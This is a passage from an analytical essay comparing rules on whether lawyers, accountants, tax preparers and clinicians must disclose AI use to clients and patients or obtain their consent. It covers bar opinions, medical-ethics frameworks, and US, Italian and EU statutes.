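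Temporary lawyers are a better comparison than the substitute surgeon, because they usually work in the background and the client's own lawyer remains in charge. In Formal Opinion 88-356, from 1988, the ABA said that a firm need not tell clients about a temporary lawyer whom one of its lawyers closely supervises. If the temporary lawyer works independently, the firm must tell the client and obtain the client's consent. The ABA reasoned that a client who hires a firm expects its lawyers to do the work or supervise it closely. The committee did not pursue the implication for AI, which is that consent would depend on supervision. A lawyer who barely checked a system's work would have to ask permission to use it, even if no client information was at risk.

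### Work that a lawyer may not leave to AI

The ABA committee allows lawyers to use AI output as a foundation for their own work, for instance by basing advice on a tool's analysis. But a lawyer may not leave it to AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do anything else that calls for the lawyer's personal judgment or participation. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma drew a similar line in the lumber case, but there the principal could have authorised the substitution. The ABA's limit is part of the duty of competence, and clients generally can't agree to incompetent representation, so a client's consent probably wouldn't remove it.

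How much the lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, the committee says that a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool by reading a smaller group of contracts and comparing them with its summaries. On the five-step scale this is deciding subject to review, so the word "alone" excludes only the top of the scale. A lawyer who reads the AI's advice, thinks it sounds right and sends it to the client has not left the job to AI alone, although she may have contributed very little to it.

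### Does the consent rule protect data better than judgment?

A firm may need a client's informed consent to use AI for a trivial task but not for one that could decide the case. If a paralegal pastes a client's medical bills into a self-learning chatbot to arrange them by date, the firm must get informed consent, with all the explanations listed above. If a partner describes the dispute in general terms, asks a chatbot whether to go to trial and bases her advice on the answer, the firm only has to consult the client.

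The committee has a reasonable defence, because it interprets the Model Rules and cannot rewrite them. The confidentiality rule forbids lawyers to reveal information without informed consent, subject to exceptions, while the choice of means has traditionally belonged to the lawyer after consultation. The committee also protects judgment by forbidding lawyers to hand it over entirely. Clients can't waive that prohibition, so it is in one sense stronger than a requirement of consent.

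That defence works when a lawyer lets a chatbot advise her clients unaided, but it is much less convincing when a partner reads the chatbot's answer and mostly defers to it. The partner has arguably complied with the prohibition, so the client's only protection is the duty to consult, which she is unlikely to perform candidly. The duty of competence requires her to use her own judgment, and telling her client that she was deferring to a chatbot would come close to admitting that she had not. She is more likely to say that she used AI to support her analysis, and the client will have no way of knowing how much analysis she did.

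The imbalance will probably grow. Many firms can now buy systems whose vendors promise not to train on client information. As these systems replace public chatbots, fewer uses of AI will need consent under the self-learning test. Lawyers may also rely on these systems for more important questions, because they are better and entering the whole file feels safe. Clients could then give consent less often even as their lawyers delegate more.

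A rule based on the 1988 opinion would address this more directly. The lawyer would have to ask the client whenever she planned to accept the AI's answer to a significant question without examining it closely. A serious weakness is that she would decide whether her own examination was close enough, but she must already make a similar decision about every temporary lawyer she supervises.

### How the states have departed from the ABA

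In January 2024, before the ABA acted, The Florida Bar's governors unanimously approved Advisory Opinion 24-1. It recommends but does not require that lawyers obtain informed consent before using a third party's generative AI program if doing so would disclose confidential information. Florida's test depends on who receives the information, not whether the tool learns from it, so it covers some closed systems that the ABA's test does not. Alaska's bar had not addressed the subject when Justia's *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules* surveyed the fifty states.

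The New York City Bar issued Formal Opinion 2024-5 about a week after the ABA's opinion. According to Ezel's *NYC-BAR 2024-08-07*, the committee declined to impose a uniform rule on disclosure and did not suggest that lawyers must disclose AI embedded in Microsoft Word, search engines, or Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services. This approach made sense for autocomplete and grammar checking, but it is less satisfactory now that research services can draft a whole memorandum. Two lawyers could rely on equally influential AI advice, and only the one who used a separate chatbot would think to tell the client.

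California has publicly changed its position on what lawyers must tell clients about AI. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the comments on the rules of conduct, and specifically to consider AI agents. The first draft of the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have required lawyers to tell clients enough to permit informed decisions when the lawyer's use of technology posed a significant risk or materially affected the scope, cost, manner or decision-making of the representation. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) pointed out that even this draft would not have required lawyers to disclose every use.

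After a round of public comment, the committee weakened the draft. The June 2026 version, as the State Bar of California summarises it, requires lawyers to evaluate what they need to communicate about technology, taking into account its novelty, its risks and benefits, the scope of the work and the client's sophistication. A lawyer could meet that duty by considering the question and deciding to say nothing. The committee also changed the threshold for when exposing information to an AI tool counts as revealing it, from a material risk of misuse to a substantial one. The proposals are not final, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists another comment period that runs until 12 January 2027.

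In the meantime, California's lawyers have new practical guidance, which the State Bar's trustees approved after Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) submitted it in May in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. A lawyer may not enter confidential information into a tool that may pose material risks to confidentiality or security unless the client gives informed consent to those risks. Nor can a lawyer delegate professional judgment to AI, and she must make sure that the client understands who is giving the advice and how the substantive decisions are being made. The guidance is rather vague about the client's right to be told that AI is involved. The lawyer need only "consider" disclosing that she intends to use AI, and disclosure "may be appropriate" where its use materially affects decision-making.

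A client probably cannot understand how substantive decisions are made without hearing about a tool that materially affects them, so the duty to ensure understanding may in practice require more disclosure than the guidance states. The provisions on fees are firmer. A California lawyer needs the client's informed written consent to add a markup to the cost of an AI tool, but not to let the tool shape her strategy.

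The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved new guidelines on 31 October 2026. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes that they are guidance and do not amend the state's rules of conduct. One of the association's aims is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands", according to Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026). The association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover communication, disclosure and consent together in Guideline 4A, separately from the two guidelines on confidentiality, and define "material use" and "consequential use" in the glossary. AI agents have their own guideline, 9E, which ends the series on supervision and directly follows the guideline on nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. By placing it there, the association treats an agent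 as something a lawyer supervises, much like an assistant. Like the ABA, the association says lawyers should not bill for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool, Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports.

In December 2025 the New York City Bar issued an opinion on AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise conversations between lawyers and clients, including tools that clients use themselves, according to CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation professionals. New York law generally lets one party to a conversation record it without telling the other. But MyShingle's *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording* (2025), which mistakenly credits the opinion to the State Bar, explains that lawyers must obtain the client's consent.

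In August 2026, the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* extended the city bar's advice to conversations with people who are not clients, such as witnesses. Lawyers who have permission may use AI to record and summarise these conversations, but the committee cautioned that they should not always do so, according to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*. A lawyer in the city thus needs clear permission before using software to write down what a client says, but the rule on using software to decide what to advise that client is much looser.

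### Florida's proposal on AI agents

*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes the newest proposal, a draft advisory opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The Florida Bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026. If it passes, the governors will probably hold a final vote in the spring.

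The drafters give an example of how a seemingly clerical task can expand. A lawyer asks an agent to manage her calendar and gives it broad access. The agent could then assign other agents to read her email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people it expects to attend, and draft agendas. A client who comes to one of those meetings may find that a program is recording a confidential conversation.

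Under the draft, lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. Lawyers should also warn clients that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice from the other side, may not protect the prompts, files and chat histories that clients create with an outside AI service. Lawyers might otherwise not think to mention a client's own use of AI. For example, if a client asks a chatbot to check her lawyer's advice, her opponent could end up using that chat as evidence.

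The bars differ on what AI agents may do under supervision. Florida's drafters would keep agents out of negotiation. California's guidance forbids lawyers to let agents make substantive legal determinations, communicate advice or act as representatives "without meaningful attorney supervision and review", which suggests that agents may do some of this with proper supervision. The ABA's prohibition applies to AI acting alone. California is stricter about courts, and does not allow agents to file documents or communicate with the judge autonomously. Lawyers have already been sanctioned for filing citations that AI invented.

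A New York City Bar committee wants to replace this variety with a national framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The committee starts from the premise that AI can assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional judgment. No bar disputes that, so a national framework would still have to settle the harder question of when lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI.

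### One settlement under several rules

Suppose a warehouse worker has injured her back and is suing the company that maintained the forklift. The company's insurer offers $180,000 to settle. Her lawyer asks an AI system what the claim is worth, and it estimates a 60% chance of winning about $400,000 at trial, for an expected value of $240,000. The lawyer subtracts $30,000 for the remaining costs and advises the worker to refuse the offer because it is less than the resulting $210,000.

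If the chance of winning were 50%, the same calculation would give $170,000, and the lawyer would probably advise her to accept. The advice depends on a difference of ten percentage points in the AI system's estimate. The worker makes the final decision, but she will base it largely on that estimate.

In the simplest version, the lawyer enters no client information, so she does not need consent under any of these rules. She describes a back injury, a forklift and a maintenance contract in terms too general to identify the worker or her case. Opinion 512 still requires her to consult the worker, because the committee gives evaluating litigation outcomes as an example of a significant decision. A useful conversation would cover where the 60% came from, whether the lawyer agrees with it and how the advice would change if it were wrong. California's guidance requires her to consider having that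 conversation. The first California draft would probably have required her to have it, since the valuation materially affects decision-making.

A generic description also gives a worse valuation, so the lawyer will be tempted to upload the medical records, the deposition transcripts and a note that the worker would accept $150,000. If the tool learns from its input, Opinion 512 requires the lawyer to get the worker's informed consent before uploading them. The lawyer would have to tell her that her medical history and the lowest settlement she would accept would go into the system, and that another user, possibly one of the insurer's lawyers, might conceivably obtain them. Many clients would refuse, and most lawyers would sensibly choose another tool rather than ask.

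The duty to ask mostly disappears with a closed system, though the AI influences the advice just as much. The table also includes an agent that exchanges offers with the insurer by email.

| How the lawyer uses AI | ABA Opinion 512 | California's 2026 guidance | Florida |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation from a generic description | Consult the client | Consider telling the client | No consent needed |
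| Valuation from the client's file, in a tool that learns from it | Obtain informed consent and consult the client | Obtain informed consent if the risk may be material | Consent recommended |
| Valuation from the client's file, in a vendor's closed system | Consult the client; consent probably unnecessary | Consider telling the client | Consent recommended |
| Agent negotiates with the insurer | Not by AI alone | Not without meaningful supervision | Never, under the proposed opinion |

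If the worker hears about the valuation tool and objects, the rules don't clearly let her veto it, although a California lawyer must follow any applicable client instructions that restrict AI. In any state, she can also dismiss her lawyer. Experiments on trust can partly show how clients react to such news.

### Italian professionals, tax preparers and accountants

Italy imposes a broader duty to tell clients about AI use, but no duty to ask for their consent. Article 13 of Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025, applies to all intellectual professions, including lawyers, accountants, architects and engineers. Professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and their own intellectual work must predominate. They must give clients information about the AI systems they use in clear, simple and exhaustive language.

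The article requires disclosure however minor the use of AI. A lawyer in Milan who uses AI to find a case would have to tell the client, while a lawyer in Chicago would not. Italian lawyers therefore avoid the difficult judgment of what is material, but a client who receives a complete list of systems may miss the one that matters. The article also does not explain how to measure whether human work predominates. If a program drafts a fifty-page contract in a minute and a lawyer spends an hour reading it, she has contributed nearly all the time but perhaps very little of the content.

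The requirement resembles an older rule in Article 2232 of the Italian Civil Code, under which professionals must carry out their engagements personally. They may use substitutes and assistants under their own direction and responsibility, but only if this is allowed by the contract or custom and by the nature of the work. Article 13 treats AI more like an assistant than a substitute and requires professionals to tell the client about it.

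American tax preparers face the most severe rule on client data. Under section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code, a preparer who knowingly or recklessly discloses a taxpayer's return information without authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Treasury regulations allow disclosure with the taxpayer's written consent, which must identify the recipient and the purpose. A line in an engagement letter about "technology partners" would not meet these requirements.

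The regulations also let a preparer in the United States send return information to another American preparer without consent for help with a return, such as data entry or electronic filing, provided the second preparer makes no substantive determinations affecting the tax. A substantive determination involves analysing, interpreting or applying the law. Companies that develop tax software count as preparers, so this exception could cover some AI vendors. If a vendor's system only copies figures from a wage statement, the preparer can probably use it without asking. The preparer may need consent if the system decides whether a home office qualifies for a deduction, but that depends on whether software can make a "determination" under regulations that the Treasury wrote before generative AI existed.

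Of this section's rules for advisers, this exception comes closest to making consent depend on who exercises judgment, but it applies only when taxpayer information leaves the preparer's office. A preparer who asks a chatbot an anonymous question about home offices and copies the answer into the return needs no consent, because the preparer has disclosed no taxpayer information.

Accountants have a milder obligation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose code of conduct many state regulators follow, recognises that clients may not expect an accountant to use an outside provider. The accountant should therefore tell the client, preferably in writing, before sharing confidential information with one. If the client objects, the accountant must either do the work without the provider or decline the engagement, so the duty to tell comes close to a duty to ask. The duty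 does not apply to providers of purely administrative support, such as software hosting. An AI service that classifies transactions and proposes their tax treatment also runs on hosted software, but it does work that the firm might otherwise have hired another accountant to do.

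## When clinicians and hospitals must tell patients

American doctors have no equivalent of Opinion 512 for AI. A hospital deciding what to tell its patients can draw on a framework from three Stanford researchers and on statements by several professional bodies. In some places it must also follow a statute, and these statutes have quite different triggers.

### Ask, tell or neither

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed their framework in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*. They started from surveys suggesting that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it. In those surveys, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. But according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, the researchers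 thought disclosing every tool would be impractical and not always good for patients, because it could overwhelm them and erode their trust.

Instead, the hospital considers two things about each tool. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, sets them out under the heading "Ask, tell, or neither?":

- **Risk of physical harm.** This depends on the risk the tool poses, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how severe the harm could be.
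- **Agency.** The patient needs a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, either by opting out or by changing her behaviour in ways that promote her interests.

The case for asking patients' permission is clearest when an AI tool could hurt them and they can realistically refuse it. Telling patients about the tool without asking permission makes more sense when they can't refuse it but can use the knowledge, such as by double-checking an answer. If the tool is nearly harmless or patients can do nothing about it, the hospital may not need to mention it at the bedside. The researchers still want hospitals to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it.

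The agency criterion departs from *Canterbury* because even a deadly risk may not be a reason to tell a patient who could do nothing about it. One of Mello's examples illustrates the difference, although she uses it to discuss liability. A hospital tool called VitalSign checks 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the predicted risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reaches 25%. One patient, Mr Park, has unusual vital signs because of earlier illnesses and recent surgery. The tool sends no alert, the nurse notices too late that he is deteriorating, and he dies.

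A notice probably would not have helped Mr Park, who needed a hospital that had tested the tool on patients like him. As Spector-Bagdady and London point out, neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of sepsis warnings. If Mr Park had opted out, the nurses would have screened him once a shift with a less accurate calculator.

When a hospital tells patients about an AI tool, Mello thinks it should explain six things: that the tool is in use, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors it (including for different groups of patients), and any choice the patient has. A sentence about AI in an admission form would cover the first and perhaps none of the others.

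The framework applies only to tools with human oversight, because autonomous AI was rare in health care when the researchers wrote. Utah has since begun pilots of autonomous AI prescribing.

### Four tools

An ambient scribe is the easiest tool to classify. It could cause physical harm, for example by writing down the wrong dose, but the doctor has a chance to correct the note. The patient has a great deal of agency, because the doctor can write the note herself if the patient declines. The hospital should therefore ask for consent, and Mello, Char and Xu provide a sample form. The form should be specific to the scribe. In a case that Gerke and Simon (2025) analyse, a patient fills in questionnaires and signs consent forms before a routine visit, but has not consented to the new listening tool.

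Many hospitals also use AI to draft replies to the messages that patients send through an online portal. A bad draft could tell someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, although a clinician should catch the error before sending it. Clinics have a reason to tell patients that software drafted a reply, because patients can then read it more sceptically and phone if it doesn't fit their symptoms, even if they can't do much about how the clinic writes its messages. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, UC San Diego Health adds a line stating that software generated part of the message and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. Members of its AI committee had doubts, since clinicians use other shortcuts without mentioning them and the label might worry patients, but they decided to include it.

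A scan-triage algorithm is a harder case. If it puts a patient with a brain haemorrhage at the back of the radiologists' queue, the delay could kill him before anyone notices the mistake. Yet he can't usefully opt out, because his scan has to go somewhere in the queue. Under the framework, the hospital therefore may not need to tell him individually, though it should tell the public that it uses such a system. The answer could be different for an outpatient, because someone who knows that software has marked her scan as non-urgent can ring the hospital if she gets worse.

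*Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* reports that interviewees in Northern Ireland had mixed views about such tools. Some suggested that patients may not need to be told about the AI once the initial testing is over, provided a clinician takes responsibility for it. The National Health Service's information for patients treats their consent to AI as implied.

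Treatment recommenders are the most important of the four and the hardest to sort. In Cohen's prostate cancer example, a bad recommendation could leave a man incontinent for no benefit. If he knows AI was involved, he can ask whether the doctor reached the same view independently, or get a second opinion. So the doctor should at least tell him. Whether she should also ask his permission depends on whether he could refuse the tool, and by the time they talk she has probably seen its answer and can't forget it. For his permission to mean anything, someone has to ask before the software runs.

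*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* sensibly proposes that doctors give such a patient the AI's estimate, its uncertainty and their own assessment, and that the patient be able to request an assessment by humans alone. Cohen also asks whether a doctor who overrules the AI must say so. Disagreement could matter more to a patient than agreement, because it means there are two answers and the patient has heard only one.

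### A rival with no "neither"

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose a different scheme, which they developed after interviewing 20 members of patient and family advisory councils in a large hospital network. It has three tiers:

| Tier | What the patient receives | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Written notice, for example on a website; no response needed | Low-risk systems, which they think are the majority |
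| Assent | A short notice, after which the patient must agree | Intermediate-risk systems that the patient can refuse without added risk |
| Informed consent | A discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives | High-risk systems, and intermediate-risk ones where refusing would increase the risk |

Under one proposed framework, ambient scribes fall in the assent tier because a recording exposes private information and a mistake in the record can last. A patient who refuses the scribe loses nothing medically. But a patient with severe depression who refuses a chatbot shown to make psychotherapy more effective may do worse, and so needs a full discussion before deciding.

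Stein and colleagues disagree with Mello, Char and Xu mainly over tools that patients can do nothing about. Stein and colleagues would disclose these too, because some patients value knowing about AI even when they can't refuse it. This is closer to what patients told Pew, and a notice on a website costs little. But few patients will read it, so the two schemes may differ less in practice than they seem to. The Stanford framework also calls for general openness about AI, even where it requires neither notice nor consent.

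Stein and colleagues address delegation better than the Stanford criteria do. They count a tool as high-risk if doctors are very likely to accept its answers without checking, even if a doctor is officially in charge. Using a treatment recommender that doctors almost never overrule would therefore require informed consent. The Stanford criteria account for this reliance only indirectly, through the likelihood that errors will reach patients.

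Stein and colleagues think, however, that a doctor who overrules the AI need not tell the patient, since patients expect her to use her judgment and she already doesn't mention every conflict between a scan and a blood test. That is reasonable for minor disagreements, but less so when the AI recommended surgery and the doctor prefers to wait.

The scheme depends more on its reasoning than on its survey evidence, which is thin. Participants agreed strongly that all patients should be informed about AI (an average of 4.48 out of 5) but were close to neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out (3.33). Nearly all were white, most had degrees, and as volunteers on a hospital's advisory council they probably trust hospitals more than most people do.

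### Would disclosure overwhelm patients?

Physicians often object that patients can't absorb a notice for every tool. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, they said that requiring disclosure could overwhelm patients and add to the administrative burden. A bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should also need permission for each type of suture, and whether a doctor on call at night should have to disclose looking something up. Patient advocates and ethicists tended to want notice at the point of care, especially when AI helped with diagnosis, treatment planning, or messages to patients.

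The suture comparison is a good argument against disclosing everything. Looking something up is at the bottom of the five-step scale, and a suture doesn't settle any question the patient asked the surgeon to judge. But the comparison is a poor argument against disclosing a treatment recommender, because a recommender may settle the question the patient came to ask.

Stein and colleagues add that AI differs from the aids doctors already use without telling patients. It is often impossible to explain, the evidence that it helps patients is inconsistent, and it typically prompts an action instead of just supplying information. It also usually appears on the doctor's screen without her asking. This last difference seems especially important because a doctor who looks up a guideline has noticed that she needs help and knows afterwards that she had it.

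*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a more practical response, a layered disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says in one sentence that AI will assist her and that a human remains responsible. She then spends about 30 seconds explaining the tool's purpose and main limitations, such as weaker performance in patients over 75, and offers a link to a longer explanation. She checks the patient's understanding by asking him to say in his own words what the AI adds.

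This works well for one tool, but repeating it for all four tools above in a single visit would take four to six minutes of a fifteen-minute appointment. The physicians' concern is therefore valid, but it supports choosing which tools to discuss, as both frameworks do. A hospital could publish a list of all its AI systems, mention the few that matter to a particular visit, and ask permission for those the patient can refuse.

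Some physicians also fear that disclosure will create distrust. Mello counters with the argument that candour builds trust, and adds that the use of AI will come to light in litigation anyway. Hospitals are unlikely to gain trust by staying silent if patients later learn about the software from a lawyer.

### What the professional bodies ask for

A broad 2023 principle from the American Medical Association (AMA) calls for "appropriate disclosure and documentation" when AI directly affects patient care, access to care, medical decision-making, communications or the medical record. These categories cover all four tools, including the scribe (through the record) and the portal message (through communications). But because the AMA calls only for "appropriate" disclosure, doctors have a lot of discretion.

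Some members thought a later draft went too far. In a 2024 report, the AMA's section for physicians in integrated practices objected that the draft contradicted itself, because it called for transparency requirements that suit the people who use them but then recommended documenting and disclosing AI at every step of treatment. The section's workgroup preferred a balanced approach. The policy in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, from November 2024, bases disclosure decisions on a tool's risk and impact, roughly as Mello, Char and Xu later recommended.

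The AMA's 2026 decisions concern transparency towards doctors more than towards patients. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates at the June meeting wanted AI tools to give physicians enough information to make sound decisions, including the strength of the underlying evidence. They also strongly recommended training doctors before they use AI in the medical record. In November the association adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, which it announced in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* (AMA, 2026).

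The June delegates demanded much more disclosure from insurers. The AMA wants a law requiring health plans that use AI to refuse coverage to give the physician and the patient the specific clinical logic, the evidence and the tool's version history. Insurers have a financial reason to refuse coverage, which partly justifies a stricter rule. But a patient might also reasonably want to know the clinical logic when her own doctor's software recommends against a treatment.

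The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, published *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in 2024. It encourages boards to develop guidelines for telling patients about AI in ways that improve understanding without creating unnecessary administrative work. The federation also holds doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendations. Its advice binds doctors only if a state board adopts it.

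Psychologists should generally ask patients for consent to use AI, rather than only tell them about it as doctors generally should. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) tells psychologists to obtain informed consent by explaining an AI tool's purpose, how they will use it, and its potential benefits and risks. This stricter standard probably has something to do with how private therapy is, and the difference also appears in Illinois law.

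### What triggers each statute

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters, but not about appointments or bills. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2259* (2025), a bill introduced in February 2025, contains the same exemption. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 489, has prohibited AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence, but it doesn't require doctors to tell patients about AI.

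Texas has two laws that require telling patients when AI is used in their care. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, must disclose this to their patients and review the AI's output. HB 149 took effect in January 2026 and covers any AI system used in relation to a health care service or treatment. The provider must tell the patient by the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The legislature placed this duty in a section mainly about government agencies, so whether it applies to private doctors is debatable.

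Italy's disclosure rule is similarly broad. Article 7 of Law 132/2025 gives patients the right to know that AI is being used in their care, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* interprets this as a legal duty to tell patients whenever AI is used. The decision must remain with the doctor. Like Article 13, which governs lawyers and accountants, Article 7 does not require consent.

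**Recording a therapy session.** Illinois HB 1806, passed in August 2025, requires therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose, and the client can withdraw consent. The law excludes boilerplate more explicitly than the other laws discussed here, stating that accepting a general document that mentions AI among unrelated matters does not count as consent.

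Like the ABA's rules for lawyers, the Illinois law gives clients more control over their information than over who makes the judgments. A therapist needs the client's permission to let AI transcribe a session, but not to use a treatment plan that AI has drafted, as long as she reviews and approves it.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers a hospital's chatbot but not software that advises a doctor.

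The European Union has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Hospitals will then have to assign competent staff to oversee these systems and, under Article 26, tell people when a system on the list makes or assists a decision about them. This duty covers only the listed uses, and most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the list. Even after August 2028, the Act will therefore apparently give patients no right to be told that an AI device has read their scan, though national law may do so, as Italy's does.

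| Law | Who must tell | When | Permission needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | AI generates a clinical message and no licensed provider reviews it | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners | They use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | No |
| Texas HB 149 | Providers of care, possibly only public ones | AI plays a part in a service or treatment | No |
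| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapists other than physicians | Before AI records or transcribes a session | Yes, specific and in writing |
| Italy, Article 7 | In practice, the doctor or hospital | AI is part of the patient's care | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The developer, through the system's design | A patient deals directly with an AI system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The hospital or other user | From December 2027, when a listed system makes or assists a decision about the patient | No |

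### The exemption for physicians in Illinois

Travis Gilly's *Except for a Physician* (2026) argues at length against the Illinois law's main exemption. In the abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gilly points out that the law covers the advanced practice psychiatric nurse but not the psychiatrist. If the two work in the same clinic and use the same scribe, the nurse needs written consent for a specific purpose and the psychiatrist does not. KevinMD's *Illinois new AI therapy ban has a loophole* (2025) argues that the exemption mainly concerns ambient listening and has little to do with AI therapists.

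Oversight by a licensing board doesn't justify exempting physicians, because psychologists answer to one too. It is also hard to argue that the legislature overlooked physicians. As Gilly notes, it had worked out what good consent would look like and then excluded the profession that most patients see. General practitioners also hear a lot about their patients' mental health. They record psychiatric histories, listen to people describe their anxiety and adjust their medication, often with an AI scribe running.

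Gilly argues that other laws do not fill this gap. Federal privacy law requires no consent if the provider classes the scribe as part of "health care operations". Illinois's criminal eavesdropping law requires a patient's agreement to a recording, but a court may infer agreement if the patient keeps talking after the doctor mentions the scribe. Courts developed that idea in cases about people in custody, and a patient who needs treatment isn't entirely free to stop talking either. Ordinary informed consent law is based on what a typical patient would want to know, so it does little to help someone with a diagnosis that most people would want to keep private.

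Gilly thinks a vague notice effectively makes such patients give something up to be seen, and that this could support a claim of disability discrimination. He cites evidence that consent to scribes falls from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients hear what the tool is, where the audio goes and which companies are involved. That supports his case for specific disclosure. The discrimination claim is more speculative, because a court would have to accept that a practice applied to every patient burdens some of them unlawfully.

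Gilly also compares the rules in Illinois, Texas and California against five questions that a good disclosure should answer, and finds that no state's rules cover all five. He points out that Texas expressly allows its public hospitals to use the kind of boilerplate line that Illinois defined as not being consent. Texas's duty to disclose covers far more uses of AI than Illinois's duty to get consent, but it can give a patient less, because the disclosure may be only a sentence in a stack of forms.

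### When review removes the duty to tell

California's exemption is sensible because a doctor who reads a draft, corrects it and sends it has made the message her own, just as if an assistant had written it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone check messages. Without it, a clinic would have to add the disclaimer even to messages a clinician had read, and might skip the review to save the clinician's time.

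The problem is that the exemption depends on whether a review took place, not on how good it was. A nurse with 60 drafts to approve needs two hours if she spends two minutes on each, but only ten minutes if she spends ten seconds on each. A clinic would probably claim the exemption either way, although a court might decide that ten seconds was not a review. The reviewer can be any licensed or certified provider, including one who has never met the patient.

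A patient is therefore least likely to hear about AI when she depends on someone else to check its work. If no one has reviewed an AI-written message, a disclaimer warns her to be careful. If someone has only glanced at it, the message looks as if her doctor wrote it, and she has no particular reason to question it. How much protection she loses depends on how often reviewers miss errors. If an error gets through, she may never find out that software made it, so she may not think to ask how carefully anyone checked.

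AB 3030 covers only communications with patients, and of the four tools, only the portal message is clearly one. A clinician usually reviews that message, which exempts it. A Californian whose doctor uses all four tools could therefore go through an entire illness without any notice under the law. The same patient should be told about the treatment recommender and perhaps the others in Texas, and about every tool used in her care in Italy. Under the AI Act's current duties, she would probably be told about none of them, because she never deals directly with the AI.

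In Texas, by contrast, SB 1188 requires practitioners to review the AI's output and still tell the patient that AI was used. This is the better approach for diagnosis and treatment, where even after review the patient may want to know how far the doctor relied on the software. The case for disclosure is weaker for routine messages, where patients could soon stop reading a label that appears on every reviewed reply.

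UC San Diego's label could be a compromise, since it acknowledges the review and names the reviewer. A clinician named on it has some reason to read the draft properly. California could also keep the exemption but require clinics to record how long reviewers spend on drafts and how often they change them. A clinic whose reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds would then have to resume using the disclaimer.

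## What a person must understand before agreeing

A patient may not understand a clinic's AI tool even after the clinic tells her about it, and philosophers disagree about how much she must understand to give informed consent.

### Three accounts of understanding

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) describe two senses of informed consent in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The second, which they call effective consent, is whatever satisfies the rules of the hospital or the legal system.

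A person can give either kind of consent without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin after detailed discussions with the transplant team. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect because nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery in her state. With AI, the reverse is more likely. A patient who signs an admission form unread has not authorised the use of the software it mentions, but she may still have given effective consent to it.

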